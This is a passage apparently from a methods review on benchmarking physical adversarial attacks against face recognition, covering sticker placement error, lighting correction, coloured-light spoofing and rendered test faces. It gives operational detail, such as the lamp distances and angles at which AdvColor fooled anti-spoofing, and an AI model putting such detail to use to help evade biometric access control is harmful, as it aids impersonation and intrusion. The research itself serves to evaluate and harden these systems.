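Expression mattered much more than light for persons 04 and 09, but the two mattered about equally for person 07. Three people are too few to show which pattern is typical. The light levels may have had little effect because phone cameras adjust their exposure automatically, which partly cancels a change in brightness.

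The sticker's effect on person 09 depended strongly on expression. With the sticker on, this person scored 0.50 with a neutral expression and 0.65 with an open mouth, so at a threshold of 0.60 the attack would succeed only with the neutral expression. Without the sticker, opening the mouth lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.82, which should have made dodging easier. But the sticker lowered the score by 0.43 with a neutral expression and by only 0.17 with an open mouth.

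This may be because an open mouth moves the landmarks that the software uses to align the face, which would shift or shrink the sticker in the aligned picture. But opening the mouth hardly changed the sticker scores of persons 04 and 07, so the cause could also be a slightly different sticker position on person 09.

A change of expression can weaken an impersonation attack without changing the bare-face score much. When person 07 wore a sticker meant to imitate person 08, the score against person 08 was 0.37 with a neutral expression and 0.22 with a sad one, while the bare-face score only changed from 0.20 to 0.18. Person 07's dodging sticker scored 0.44 with the neutral expression and 0.43 with the sad one. A benchmark therefore cannot measure an expression's effect on one attack and use it to correct the scores of all the others.

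The choice of conditions can also change the measured gap between two attacks. A second version of the sticker, which the researchers designed for all four expressions and varied brightness, scored 0.46 on person 09's neutral face, only 0.04 better than the first version. With the mouth open, it scored 0.54, which was 0.11 better, so a test on neutral faces alone would have missed most of its advantage.

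The paper reports these results only as averages over the camera positions, so it does not show how much the rail movement changed the scores.

### Putting the sticker back in the same place

The paper gives two sets of dodging scores for the same three people, with the same version of the sticker, a neutral expression and normal light. One set comes from its comparison of PadvFace with AdvHat and the other from its tests of expression and light.

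| Person | Bare face, comparison | Bare face, expression and light tests | Sticker, comparison | Sticker, expression and light tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 04 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 07 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 09 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Between the two sets, the bare-face scores differ by at most 0.05, but the sticker scores differ by 0.13 to 0.25. At a threshold of 0.40, the sticker would succeed on all three people in the first set and fail on all three in the second. The differences in sticker scores are also larger than the average gap of 0.07 between PadvFace and AdvHat.

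The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The researchers may have designed or printed new stickers, or attached the old ones in slightly different places. A change in the person, the camera or the lamp is less likely, because it would probably have affected the bare-face scores too. Two impersonation stickers have the same scores in both parts of the paper, perhaps because the researchers reused the recordings.

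Other studies suggest that position matters. In Komkov and Petiushko's digital tests, the hat sticker worked better the closer it sat to the eyes, so they had people pull the hat down as far as possible. Kaznacheev and colleagues found that trimming the lower edge of their forehead patch, near the eyebrows, almost eliminated its effect, while trimming the top made little difference. Neither group measured the effect of removing and reapplying a sticker, but one that sits a little too high could plausibly lose much of its strength.

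Some attacks are easier to put back in the same place than others. The nose and ears hold spectacles in place. While designing their pattern, Sharif and colleagues put small green markers on a 3D-printed pair to locate the pattern in each picture. A hand-held phone can shift from one trial to the next. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, three painters applied each pattern by hand in 5 to 10 minutes, so each application could differ slightly from the last.

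Testers can measure this error by filming an attack, removing and refitting it, and filming again, preferably on another day. If refitting the same sticker changes the score by 0.10, a gap of 0.07 between two attacks on one person means little. None of the eight studies reports such a test. Leonenkova and colleagues came closest, running five trials of every patch, but reported only an overall success rate.

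*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* used face images recaptured from a laptop screen instead of live people, to avoid differences in expression and presentation.

### Wider angles

PadvFace's range of 5 degrees is narrow for a camera at a door or in a corridor. Sharif and colleagues had three people move their heads up and down, left and right, and in a circle, and used software to estimate the head angles in every picture. They fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor changes the odds that the attack succeeds.

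For recognition models built on the VGG network, each degree of turning or nodding away from the camera multiplied the attack's odds of success by 0.94. The odds would fall by about 27% at 5 degrees and 65% at 17 degrees. For models built on OpenFace, nodding instead raised the odds, tripling them at 10 degrees. These estimates come from only three people, but they suggest that a narrow test can miss both the size and direction of the effect.

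The hat sticker's effect depended on head angle because more of the sticker was visible when people leaned forward. In that position their similarity score stayed below 0.2, and it rose gradually as they lifted their heads. A vertical movement of 2 degrees would hardly show this change. As a control, Komkov and Petiushko also photographed people in every pose wearing the same hat without the sticker.

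Comparing results across studies cannot replace a test of this kind. In 2016, wearers of the original spectacle frames moved their heads slightly and dodged recognition in an average of 96% of images. When the same researchers retested the method in 2018 with larger movements, the average was 67%. But the recognition models had also changed, and their training now included pictures with generated spectacles. Most of the fall also came from one person, for whom frames of the normal size had already failed against one model in 2016. We therefore cannot tell from the two averages how much of the fall was due to head movement.

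### Other kinds of light and other cameras

PadvFace was tested in a windowless room with a lamp that always shone from the front. The test varied the amount of light but not its direction or colour, and left out sunlight and mixed lighting. Because the paper gives no lux values, another laboratory cannot reproduce its "dark" setting. Kim and colleagues created nine lighting conditions from five lamps, including lamps at the sides and on the ceiling, which shows that a laboratory can vary direction without much equipment.

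Sharif and colleagues placed a lamp about 45 degrees to the attacker's left and tested five light levels, from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. The light level had no statistically significant effect on success, but they had designed the spectacles using pictures taken at the same five levels. When they left out their model of how light changes the printed colours, one attacker's average dodging success fell from 88% to 40%. The drop was only marginally significant (p = 0.06), but it suggests that an attack can seem insensitive to light because its designers prepared for the exact lighting used in the test.

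PadvFace's second version had an advantage because its designers used the four expressions that later appeared in the test. A benchmark should therefore keep some light levels and expressions hidden from the people who design the attacks.

Kaznacheev and colleagues compared indoor light with daylight. Their patch caused ArcFace to misidentify people in 63% of frames indoors and 66% outdoors when the system searched one public dataset for matches, and in 67% and 72% when it searched another. These differences are small, but they are weak evidence that the patch works equally well outdoors, because the paper gives no rates for the same people without the patch. Its limitations section also describes the physical test as indoor, which conflicts with the daylight results.

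None of the eight studies reports using more than one camera. In the PadvFace protocol, the test pictures also resemble the reference image unusually closely, because both were taken from about 50 cm in the same normal light. This helps explain why bare faces scored 0.92 on average. An employee's enrolment picture may be years old and come from a different camera, so her bare-face score would probably be lower, and an attack would not have to reduce it as much. Researchers could record each session with several cameras side by side, which would add little time for the volunteers.

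### Measuring the pose instead of fixing it

Wider angles require real head movement at some point, because a rail cannot reproduce the changing light on a turning face. The movement does not have to be identical each time. Researchers can estimate the head angle in every frame, as Sharif and colleagues did, and compare attacked and unattacked frames of the same person at similar angles, such as 10 to 15 degrees to the left.

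This works only if the volunteers cover the same range of angles in every recording and the attack does not disturb the software that estimates the angle. A pattern over the eyebrows or around the eyes might disturb it, but measuring the angle with a sensor on the back of the head would avoid this problem. The rail would still be useful for small angles, where it can detect differences that natural head movement would hide.

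## Matching the lighting to the image and varying the background

When a volunteer wears a printed sticker, the same light falls on the sticker and the face. But if a researcher digitally pastes the sticker into a photograph, it keeps the colours of the design file. Its white areas have the highest possible pixel value, even if the person is standing in a dim corridor. The sticker also lacks the yellow tint of the lamp, the shadow of the person's hair and the slight blur of the lens, so the test measures an object that could not exist in that scene.

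Whether the sticker looks right depends on the brightness, colour and direction of the light, and on the sticker's gloss. Brightness raises or lowers all pixel values together, while the colour of the light changes the red, green and blue values by different amounts. Light from one side makes that side of the face brighter, and the sticker's brightness has to change in the same way as it curves around the forehead. Gloss adds highlights that have the colour of the lamp and can hide the pattern underneath. These highlights move when the camera moves, unlike the shading on a matte surface.

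### Correcting with a white and a black reference

The simplest correction handles brightness and colour. It requires two surfaces in the scene whose reflectance, the share of light they reflect, is known. For each colour channel,

pixel value = gain × reflectance + offset.

The gain depends mainly on the light and the exposure. The offset covers stray light in the lens and the sensor's own black level.

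Suppose a white card of reflectance 0.9 has a pixel value of 180 and a black card of reflectance 0.05 has a value of 20, on a linear scale from 0 to 255. The gain is (180 − 20) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 188.2, and the offset is 20 − 188.2 × 0.05 = 10.6. A mid-grey area of reflectance 0.5 should therefore have a value of 188.2 × 0.5 + 10.6, or about 105, instead of the 128 it would have if pasted in unchanged.

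| Part of the pattern | Reflectance | Pasted unchanged | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.05 | 13 | 20 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 128 | 105 |
| White | 0.9 | 230 | 180 |

The correction darkens the white and the grey but lightens the black, so the pattern loses about a quarter of its contrast. Subtracting a constant cannot do this. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021), which studied patches against object detectors, found that printed patches were on average 30 levels darker in photographs than their digital versions. It simulated printing by blurring the patch and subtracting 30 from all three channels. One patch that had worked only on the computer also worked in print after being redesigned with this simulation. But 30 is the average for one combination of printer, camera and light.

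Calculating the gain and offset separately for each channel also corrects the colour cast. If the values above are for red, and the same cards measure 120 and 16 in blue under a warm lamp, the mid-grey should appear at 105 in red and 71 in blue.

The method needs linear pixel values, which are proportional to the amount of light. Ordinary image files store values on a curve, so researchers have to undo the curve first. The white card's pixel values must also stay below 255, because an overexposed card gives too low a gain.

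Two cards cannot capture how a printer changes individual colours. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, the PadvFace researchers printed and photographed a palette of colours, then trained a small neural network to predict how each would come out. This method handles more complicated colour changes, but the palette has to be photographed again for another printer, camera or lamp.

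### How much realistic lighting changes the results

The best measurement of this comes from *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. *REAP* fits each attack patch to the angle and lighting of its sign. It estimates an offset from the sign's darker pixels and a gain from the difference between the darker and lighter pixels. It applies the same gain and offset to all three colour channels, so it corrects brightness and contrast but not a colour cast.

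Leaving out the lighting correction raised the attack success rate against two object detectors, by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. The correction for viewing angle mattered less. A pattern pasted at full brightness can therefore seem much more effective than it is.

Unrealistic tests can also change which attack looks strongest. When Hingun and colleagues placed small patches on drawn signs, the success rate against Faster R-CNN was 73%, compared with 39% on photographed signs. The gap varied so much between types of sign that success on the drawn signs did not predict the ranking on the photographed ones. The drawn signs differed in more than lighting, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of lighting.

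The researchers checked their correction by photographing 11 real signs, with and without a patch, in four scenes with different lighting, giving 44 pairs of pictures. The typical error was 0.11, which is about 28 levels out of 255 if their scale runs from 0 to 1. More complicated methods did no better. So even a good simple correction leaves a visible error, and a benchmark should report the size of that error.

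Road signs are flat, unlike faces, and detecting a sign is a different task from comparing two faces. None of the face studies compares the same pattern with and without lighting correction. The nearest evidence comes from the 2018 spectacles test, in which one attacker's dodging success fell when the designers ignored how light changes printed colours. That result concerns how an attack is designed, whereas the REAP figures concern how it is evaluated.

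Some evidence suggests that brightness matters little. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (Shao, 2023) found that patches could lose much of their brightness and still work, and that they resisted changes of colour. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested the effect of brightness with a real lamp and a printed patch meant to hide household objects from the YOLO detector. Dimming the room hardly weakened the patch, but brightening the room until the picture was overexposed made the patch useless, because its lighter colours all reached the maximum pixel value. A digital copy kept working over the whole range of brightness.

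These findings are compatible because dimming preserves the ratios between the light and dark parts of a pattern, while overexposure erases some of them. A test that only darkens the image would miss the attack's failure under overexposure.

Colour was harder to simulate. The physical patch stopped working under light from roughly blue to magenta, but the digital version was only slightly affected, and at different hues. Schack and colleagues then trained a neural network to find the changes in brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that best reproduced a photograph taken under coloured light. A lower detector score means a stronger attack, and the detector scored 0.40 on the real photograph but only 0.14 on the digital match.

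This gap of about 64% may overstate the difficulty. The network learned from only 23 images and applied the same changes to the whole picture, although a lamp lights some parts of a scene more than others. The detector was also less consistent on digitally recoloured images in general, which may explain part of the gap. Still, recolouring a finished photograph is a poor substitute for photographing the scene under a different lamp.

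### Using the shape of the face

A single gain and offset gives the whole pattern the same light. To make one side of a forehead sticker darker than the other, researchers need the shape of the face. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, use a standard model in which

image = reflectance × shading(N, L).

N gives the direction of the face's surface at each point, and L describes the light. The model represents the face as a matte surface, whose brightness depends on its angle to the light but not on the camera's position. L consists of nine numbers, the coefficients of simple patterns called spherical harmonics, which range from equal light on all sides to broad gradients across the scene.

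To insert a sticker, software fits a three-dimensional face to the photograph and estimates the nine numbers. It then calculates the shading at each point on the forehead and multiplies the sticker's reflectance by that shading. To change the light on an existing photograph, it multiplies each pixel by the new shading divided by the old. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* puts its patterns on a fitted face and renders them under chosen lights, but leaves out the colour changes caused by printing.

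Nine numbers describe soft light well but cannot reproduce the sharp edge of a shadow under the nose or a hat brim. The matte assumption leaves out the shine of oily skin, plastic frames and laminated paper. In deep shadow, the original shading is close to zero, so dividing by it amplifies noise.

A lamp very close to the face can also create more complex lighting patterns, as *Improved Detection of Face Presentation Attacks Using Image Decomposition* (2021) notes. If a lamp is 50 cm from the nose, for example, a part of the head 12 cm further back receives about 35% less light because of distance alone.

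A single photograph also cannot show whether skin looks dark because it reflects little light or because the room is dim. If the software attributes dark skin to poor lighting, it will make the sticker too dark. The error would vary with skin colour and could look like a difference in how well the attack works on different people. Placing a reference card beside the face avoids this error.

Few researchers have tested lighting by rendering a whole scene. *RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks that use 3D rendering, names only two that do this, both from 2019, and attributes the small number to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a scene.

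### When the light itself causes the error

Wei and colleagues classify lighting attacks separately from projected patterns because their effect can look like an ordinary change of light. Zhang and colleagues searched for lights that would lower a face's similarity to its original photograph. They then digitally relit pictures of 1,000 people and compared the relit pictures with other pictures of the same people.

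The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a pair of pictures of the same person scores higher than a pair showing different people. Random guessing gives 0.5. They designed the attack on FaceNet, then tried the same pictures on two other models.

| Lighting | FaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.961 |
| Random change, medium | 0.993 | 0.926 | 0.942 |
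| Random change, large | 0.951 | 0.877 | 0.884 |
| Attack light, medium | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.849 |
| Attack light, large | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.733 |

Random light caused errors without any attacker, so a test in varied light has to measure how often the light alone makes the system fail on bare faces. The attack light caused many more errors within the same limits. Some of the errors at the large setting may come from unnatural-looking images, because the attack also reduced picture quality more than random light did on two automatic measures.

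The physical evidence is much more limited. The researchers photographed one volunteer, calculated an attack light and reproduced it with a bulb on a robotic arm. The volunteer's similarity score fell from 0.71 to 0.59, whereas the digitally relit picture had scored 0.31. The real light achieved only about 30% of the predicted drop, although the two pictures looked very similar. A benchmark should validate a lighting simulation by comparing recognition scores as well as appearance.

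The position of the light also matters. For small changes, the models were most sensitive to light from four positions around the centre of the face. For large changes, they were more sensitive to light from below. A protocol that uses one frontal lamp at several strengths, such as PadvFace's with three levels, would not reveal this.

AdvColor is a different kind of lighting attack. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) shone coloured light on printed portraits and photographed them with a phone. The system they attacked had an anti-spoofing model, which should reject pictures of faces, followed by a quality check and a face comparison. The anti-spoofing model accepted 7% of the prints without the coloured lamp and 96% in the best set-up with it. In that set-up, 88% got through the whole system.

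AdvColor uses light to make a printed portrait pass for a live person, and the face comparison then correctly matches the portrait to the person it shows. The attack therefore shows that the system as a whole can be fooled, but not that the face comparison confuses two people.

The positions of the lamp and camera strongly affected the results. The attack worked best with the lamp 60 cm away, because a closer lamp caused glare and a more distant one left the print dark. It also worked better with the lamp 30 or 60 degrees to one side than nearly straight ahead, where the paper reflected the light into the camera. With the lamp at 30 degrees, three colours fooled the anti-spoofing model in 95%, 83% and 77% of photographs. These rates fell to 60%, 55% and 42% when the camera was at 30 degrees instead.

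The differences between the three colours suggest that colour matters. But the 7% baseline had no added lamp, so the difference between 7% and 96% could reflect changes in brightness and direction as well as colour. A better control would use white light from the same lamp, in the same position and at the same measured brightness.

Two commercial anti-spoofing systems accepted only 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 photographs taken under random colours. Cao and colleagues could not choose the colours for these systems, so the low rates do not show how well the systems would resist a tailored attack.

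Projected patterns need a different correction from printed ones, because a projector adds light. If the room provides 300 lux and the projector adds another 300 lux to the bright parts of its pattern, those parts receive twice as much light as the dark parts. If the room provides 900 lux, they receive only 1.33 times as much. The contrast of a matte print would be the same in both rooms.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, projected impersonation patterns onto five people and five masks or model heads. Similarity to the victim was on average 14% lower in the physical attacks than in the digital ones. The projector's response was noisy and roughly linear only in the middle of its range, so they kept the patterns within that middle range. They ran every experiment in an office with fixed lighting, which makes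 the results easier to repeat but does not show how quickly the attack would weaken in brighter light.

Steady, good lighting can also make dodging harder, because the match scores of bare faces start further above the threshold. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes its photographs of painted faces as much harder for an attacker than typical pictures from uncontrolled scenes. The paint lowered the scores, but not always below the threshold.

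### What the background can change

Little of the background remains once the software has cropped and aligned a face, but it can still affect the result earlier on, starting with the detector, which searches the whole image. In tests by Schack and colleagues, a patch could stop YOLO from detecting an object without touching it, but only within about 400 pixels. A busy poster behind a volunteer, though not optimised like such a patch, could produce extra detections or a slightly different box around the face.

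The background also affects the camera's automatic exposure. Suppose a face of reflectance 0.3 fills 20% of the picture, and the camera adjusts its exposure until the average brightness reaches a fixed level. The average reflectance is 0.14 with a dark wall of reflectance 0.1 behind the face, and 0.70 with a white wall of reflectance 0.8. The camera would therefore make the face five times as bright in front of the dark wall, which might overexpose the white parts of a sticker. Many cameras measure exposure on the face itself, which would reduce this effect.

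Automatic white balance can similarly affect colour. If a large red curtain fills the picture, the camera may correct for it as if the light were reddish, making the face and sticker bluer. A nearby wall can also reflect coloured light onto one cheek. Locking the camera settings prevents the white balance shift but not the reflection.

None of the physical face tests described above changes only the background. Kaznacheev and colleagues compared indoor light with daylight, but the surroundings changed along with the light, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. According to Wang and colleagues, laboratory studies control factors such as light, camera position and distance. Their survey mentions changing backgrounds only as a difficulty of tests in uncontrolled settings. The size of the background's effect on face recognition attacks is therefore unknown.

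The effect of the background would be easy to measure. A volunteer could sit well in front of a dark, a white and a patterned cloth in turn, under fixed lamps. The researchers would photograph the volunteer against each cloth with and without the attack, using both automatic and locked camera settings. Differences that disappear with locked settings would come from exposure or white balance. Moving the cloth close to the face would then show the effect of reflected colour.

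Complete products may depend more on the background than recognition models do. Cao and colleagues say the commercial systems resisted AdvColor partly because these systems required a wider view of the face, which exposed the edges of the printed paper. A test that submits tightly cropped pictures would remove this protection.

### What to record

Researchers should measure the light level in lux at the face, since a reading elsewhere in the room can differ. They should also report the lamp's model, colour temperature, distance and angle. Colour temperature describes how warm or cool white light is, but it is a poor description of strongly coloured light, for which a measured spectrum is better.

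A lux reading does not determine how bright a photograph will be. Schack and colleagues measured 4 to 61 lux with a sensor, but the brightness of their images corresponded to about 68 to 243 lux. They attributed the difference to the camera's exposure settings, the distribution of light in the room and the position of the sensor. The record therefore needs the exposure time, aperture, sensor sensitivity (ISO) and white balance, and whether the camera set them automatically. It should also state the camera model and any automatic processing, such as the brightening of shadows.

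A chart with white, black, grey and coloured squares lets other laboratories calculate the gain and offset for each colour channel. It should stand beside the face, in the same light but outside the area the software crops. The shading on a matte grey ball next to it would show the direction of the light. Both objects should stay in place for the attack and control photographs, because removing them could change the automatic exposure. The reference image also needs the chart and ball.

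## Rendered and recaptured faces as stand-ins for volunteers

Even with a complete record of the lamps, camera and background, a second laboratory cannot photograph the same volunteers in exactly the same poses. Some researchers therefore use stand-ins. They either render a three-dimensional model of a face, which they can turn to any angle and light from any side, or photograph a stored picture on a screen, which is called recapture. Both methods make trials much easier to repeat, but that only helps if attacks that work on the stand-in also work on people.

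### How the Face3DAdv simulator works

*Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, the 2022 paper that introduced the Face3DAdv attack, also describes a simulator for comparing attacks. The simulator turns one photograph of a face into many attacked images in four steps.

The first step fits a 3D face to the photograph. A neural network called a generator converts a list of numbers into a face shape and a texture, which is a flat image that covers the shape like a skin. The software adjusts these numbers until the face, rendered from the front in neutral light, resembles the photograph. It does so by minimising

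‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖₁,

where x is the photograph, x′ is the rendered face and f gives the embedding of each. The first term keeps the two embeddings close, so that the face keeps its identity. The second keeps the pixels close, and λ sets the balance between the two. Because the fit relies on a recognition model, the rendered face may preserve identity better for that model than for others.

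In the second step, the software replaces part of the texture with the attack pattern, inside an outline shaped like glasses, a hat or a respirator. The shape of the face does not change, so the pattern follows its curves like paint. Rendered glasses therefore have no thickness, cast no shadow and cannot slide down the nose.

The software then renders the face at chosen angles and under chosen lighting. Finally, a recognition model compares each image with the reference image, and the researchers count the successes.

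### The test protocol and the case for it

The protocol uses 200 people from the web photographs in LFW and from CelebA-HQ, a public set of high-quality celebrity portraits. The paper calls these people "experimenters", but they exist only as near-frontal photographs. The simulator produces 188 images of each:

| What varies | Range | Images per person |
|---|---|---|
| Head tilted up or down (pitch) | −15° to 15° | 30 |
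| Head turned left or right (yaw) | −15° to 15° | 30 |
| Direction of light | −60° to 60°, in steps of 6° | 20 |
| All three together | 6 pitch angles × 6 yaw angles × 3 lights | 108 |

This makes 37,600 images, over six times as many as in the PadvFace tests, and they cover a wider range of angles. The protocol does not vary expression, distance or camera.

The researchers give three reasons for simulating. A simulator can test an attack under many controlled conditions, which gives a complete picture of it. Every attack faces the same conditions, so comparisons are fair and repeatable. Rendering also takes few enough resources to make large experiments practical. The picture is complete only for the conditions that the simulator includes, but the other two advantages are real. Another laboratory with the same software, photographs and settings could reproduce the whole test.

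Rendering also revealed differences between attacks that simpler digital tests missed. When the researchers only rotated and warped flat pictures, Face3DAdv and the older EOT attack both succeeded in 98% to 99% of trials against CosFace. When they tilted the rendered heads of people from LFW, the stronger version of Face3DAdv succeeded in 87% of trials and EOT in 76%.

The researchers also set three requirements for a simulator. It must allow fine control of viewpoint, light and simple image changes such as rotation. It must produce realistic faces that keep their identity. Its results must agree with those of physical tests. The first two are properties of the software, but testing the third requires people to wear the attacks.

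### The check with five volunteers

The researchers recruited five volunteers and chose a person from LFW as the victim. They photographed each volunteer with a fixed camera in natural light and used the simulator to design patterned glasses. They then 3D-printed the glasses and attached them to the volunteers' faces. The volunteers tried to reproduce particular poses under a controlled light source.

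They compared Face3DAdv with GenAP, an earlier method that designs its patterns with a generative model of faces. The table shows impersonation success against CosFace, which the attackers had full access to. The simulated results are for people from LFW and for the stronger version of Face3DAdv.

| What varied | GenAP, simulated | GenAP, volunteers | Face3DAdv, simulated | Face3DAdv, volunteers |
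|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 69.45% | 42.43% | 87.19% | 64.62% |
| Yaw | 94.73% | 53.50% | 98.13% | 69.37% |
| Light | 98.14% | 57.70% | 98.62% | 72.40% |

Face3DAdv had the higher success rate in every row, both in simulation and on the volunteers. In both settings, changes of pitch were the hardest condition for both methods and changes of light the easiest. But success rates were 23 to 41 percentage points lower on the volunteers than in simulation, so the simulator greatly overestimated the attacks' success.

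The size of the gap between the methods also differed between simulation and the volunteers. With varied light, Face3DAdv led by only 0.5 points in simulation but by 15 on the volunteers. Both methods were close to 100% in simulation, so there was little room for a difference. To distinguish good attacks from very good ones, a simulator needs conditions hard enough that the attacks often fail.

Multiplying every attack's simulated success rate by the same factor would not solve the problem, because the factor differs between attacks. GenAP's success rate on the volunteers was 56% to 61% of its simulated rate, while Face3DAdv's was 71% to 74%. Applying GenAP's factor to Face3DAdv would have predicted about 53% success for changes of pitch, but the actual rate was 65%.

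The agreement on the order of the two methods is also weak evidence. A simulator with no predictive value would have a 50% chance of ranking two methods correctly. The three rows are not independent tests, because the same five people took part in each. A correct ranking of five methods would be much more convincing, because there are 120 possible orders.

Even this agreement depends on which version of Face3DAdv the volunteers wore, and the paper does not specify it. The weaker version changes the pattern's pixels directly instead of searching with the face generator. Under varied light, it succeeded in 96.90% of simulated trials on LFW, slightly less often than GenAP. If the volunteers wore that version, the order held for pitch and yaw but not for light.

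The choice of people can also change the ranking. In the simulations that varied pitch, yaw and light together, EOT beat GenAP 60% to 48% on LFW faces but lost 32% to 49% on CelebA-HQ faces. The attacks, target model and range of conditions were the same. Five volunteers could easily differ from the LFW faces as much as the CelebA-HQ faces do.

The ranking also varied with the kind of object. For hat patterns against CosFace, Face3DAdv beat AdvHat when pitch varied (75% to 63%) but lost when the light varied (80% to 90%). The researchers did not repeat the hat comparison on volunteers.

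We also don't know why success was lower on the volunteers. The simulator left out the colour changes caused by printing, and the real glasses may not have sat exactly where the design assumed. The volunteers may have missed some of the poses, and their faces may have been harder to match to the victim. The paper doesn't report the number of photographs or the exact angles and light levels in the physical test.

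The researchers could have run a better check by rendering the same five volunteers in the same glasses, at the angles and under the lighting of the physical test. They already had a photograph of each volunteer and had used the simulator to design the glasses. Any difference between the rendered and physical results would have come from the simulation rather than from a change of people. The paper does not report this comparison.

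The physical test also measured whether the attacks passed a commercial liveness service. Only 5% of the GenAP images passed, compared with 86% of the Face3DAdv images. If passing the service and matching the victim were independent, about 3% of GenAP attempts and 62% of Face3DAdv attempts would have succeeded under varied light, a far larger gap than for matching alone. Rendered faces can't be used to measure this, because a liveness detector is supposed to reject any rendering, regardless of the attack pattern on it.

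The attack has a later journal article, *Face3DAdv* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) tested a defence in a different rendered environment, built on the face generator EG3D. Against an undefended model, impersonation succeeded in 100% of trials for MIM and EOT, 99% for GenAP and 89% for "3DAdv", apparently the same attack as Face3DAdv. This nearly reverses the order in the 2022 simulator, where Face3DAdv easily beat MIM. The two studies probably used different angles and attack settings, so both rankings could be right, but a ranking from one simulator may not hold in another.

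### What a stronger check would compare

Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2022), in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, express the required agreement as a formula. Let L_s be the model's loss on a simulated image, which measures how wrong its answer is, and let L_r be its loss on the matching real image. Simulated failures are informative about real ones if

P(|L_s − L_r| < ε) > θ,

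where ε is small and θ is close to 1. In other words, the two losses should nearly always be similar.

This is a stricter test than comparing average success rates, which can match even when the simulation mispredicts every trial. For example, an attack might succeed in simulation only when the head turns left, and in reality only when it turns right. If the head turns each way in half the trials, both success rates are 50%.

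*AdvScene* came closer to this standard with patches on ordinary objects. Its software reconstructs a real scene from photographs from several positions, adds the patch to the reconstruction and renders new views. The researchers also photographed real patches from matching positions in seven scenes. The agreement between success rates in the rendered and real pictures was 99.30%, compared with 93.54% when the researchers pasted a flat patch into the pictures.

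Although overall agreement was 93.54%, the pasted patch often appeared to work in close views from the side, where the real one almost never did. A high overall rate can therefore hide serious errors in particular conditions. The method also assumes a mostly static scene and a surface that does not change shape, so it may be less accurate for a sticker on a moving face.

Attacks also lost strength in other tests on objects, as they did in the Face3DAdv check. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66. Printed patches lowered it only to 0.90, a drop less than a quarter as large. In the relighting test by Zhang and colleagues, the real lamp also had a much weaker effect than the digital test predicted.

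The direction of an effect may be easier to simulate than its size. Schack and colleagues found that both a printed and a digital patch kept working when tilted backwards or sideways by up to 40 degrees, but failed when rotated by more than 20 degrees in the plane of the picture. Both also worked better when they were larger, but the digital patch was stronger throughout.

### Finding a known weakness

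Ruiz and colleagues tested their simulator by deliberately giving recognition models a weakness. They trained one network without pictures of faces turned more than about 45 degrees to one side, another without faces turned that far to the other side, and a third on all the pictures. They then rendered 25 artificial people from the front and at various angles, and measured how similar each angled view was to the frontal one.

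The two weakened networks scored 0.18 and 0.16 lower than the normal one at full profile on the side missing from their training. For frontal faces, the difference was at most 0.01. The simulator therefore revealed the weakness where the researchers had put it. It was less precise for the first network, which also scored 0.10 lower on the side included in its training.

This is good evidence that rendered faces can reveal which head angles reduce a model's performance. It doesn't show how large the drop would be for real people, and none of the faces wore a physical attack.

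The researchers also compared two ways of choosing test faces. A network that was 99.1% accurate on LFW recognised 99% of 100 randomly generated people in profile. When an algorithm searched for faces that would fool the network, accuracy fell to 36%. The 99% and 99.1% figures are not directly comparable, because the rendered test contained only pairs of the same person, while LFW also contains pairs of different people.

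The drop to 36% shows how much the choice of test cases matters. In a harder version that also varied the pose, the search found 51 failures in 12,587 attempts, about four times the rate of random sampling. Researchers benchmarking worn attacks could use such a search to look for angles where an attack suddenly stops working, then ask volunteers to pose at those angles.

Without that last step, some of the failures might exist only in the simulator. Many of the faces that fooled the network had long noses, tucked jaws, very pale or dark skin, or asymmetrical features. Some real people look like this, but an automatic search can also exploit unrealistic combinations of features. Ruiz and colleagues list the difference between simulated and real images as a limitation.

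### A comparable benchmark for object detectors

Object detection researchers have used simulation on a larger scale. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. The reasons for using simulation resemble those of the Face3DAdv researchers. Physical experiments take time and money, and it is nearly impossible to photograph two attacks at exactly the same angle and in the same light.

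For each attack, the simulator rendered 3 objects in 10 kinds of weather, from 2 heights, 8 directions and 5 distances, at 3 locations. This gives 7,200 images per attack, with the same combinations of conditions for every attack. The simulator also rendered the objects with no attack and with random noise on their surfaces. The random noise serves the same purpose as plain or randomly coloured glasses in a face test, and adding it to a simulation takes almost no extra effort. The Face3DAdv protocol has no such control.

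The benchmark defines the attack success rate as

1 − M_attack / M_clean,

where M is usually the share of objects that the detector finds. If a detector finds 80% of unattacked people in a set of scenes and 60% of attacked ones, the success rate is 25%. This takes the detector's ordinary failures into account, unlike a raw count of missed people.

Some attacks on vehicle detection exceeded 70%, but most attacks on person detection stayed below 20%. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because many person attacks use flat patches, which work well only from certain views. Some attacks also performed differently than in their original papers, which the researchers attribute to newer detectors and more demanding conditions. Both explanations are plausible, but the rendering itself could also have changed how well the attacks worked. Testing a few of the attacks on real objects in matching conditions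 would help separate these causes.

### Photographing a screen instead of a person

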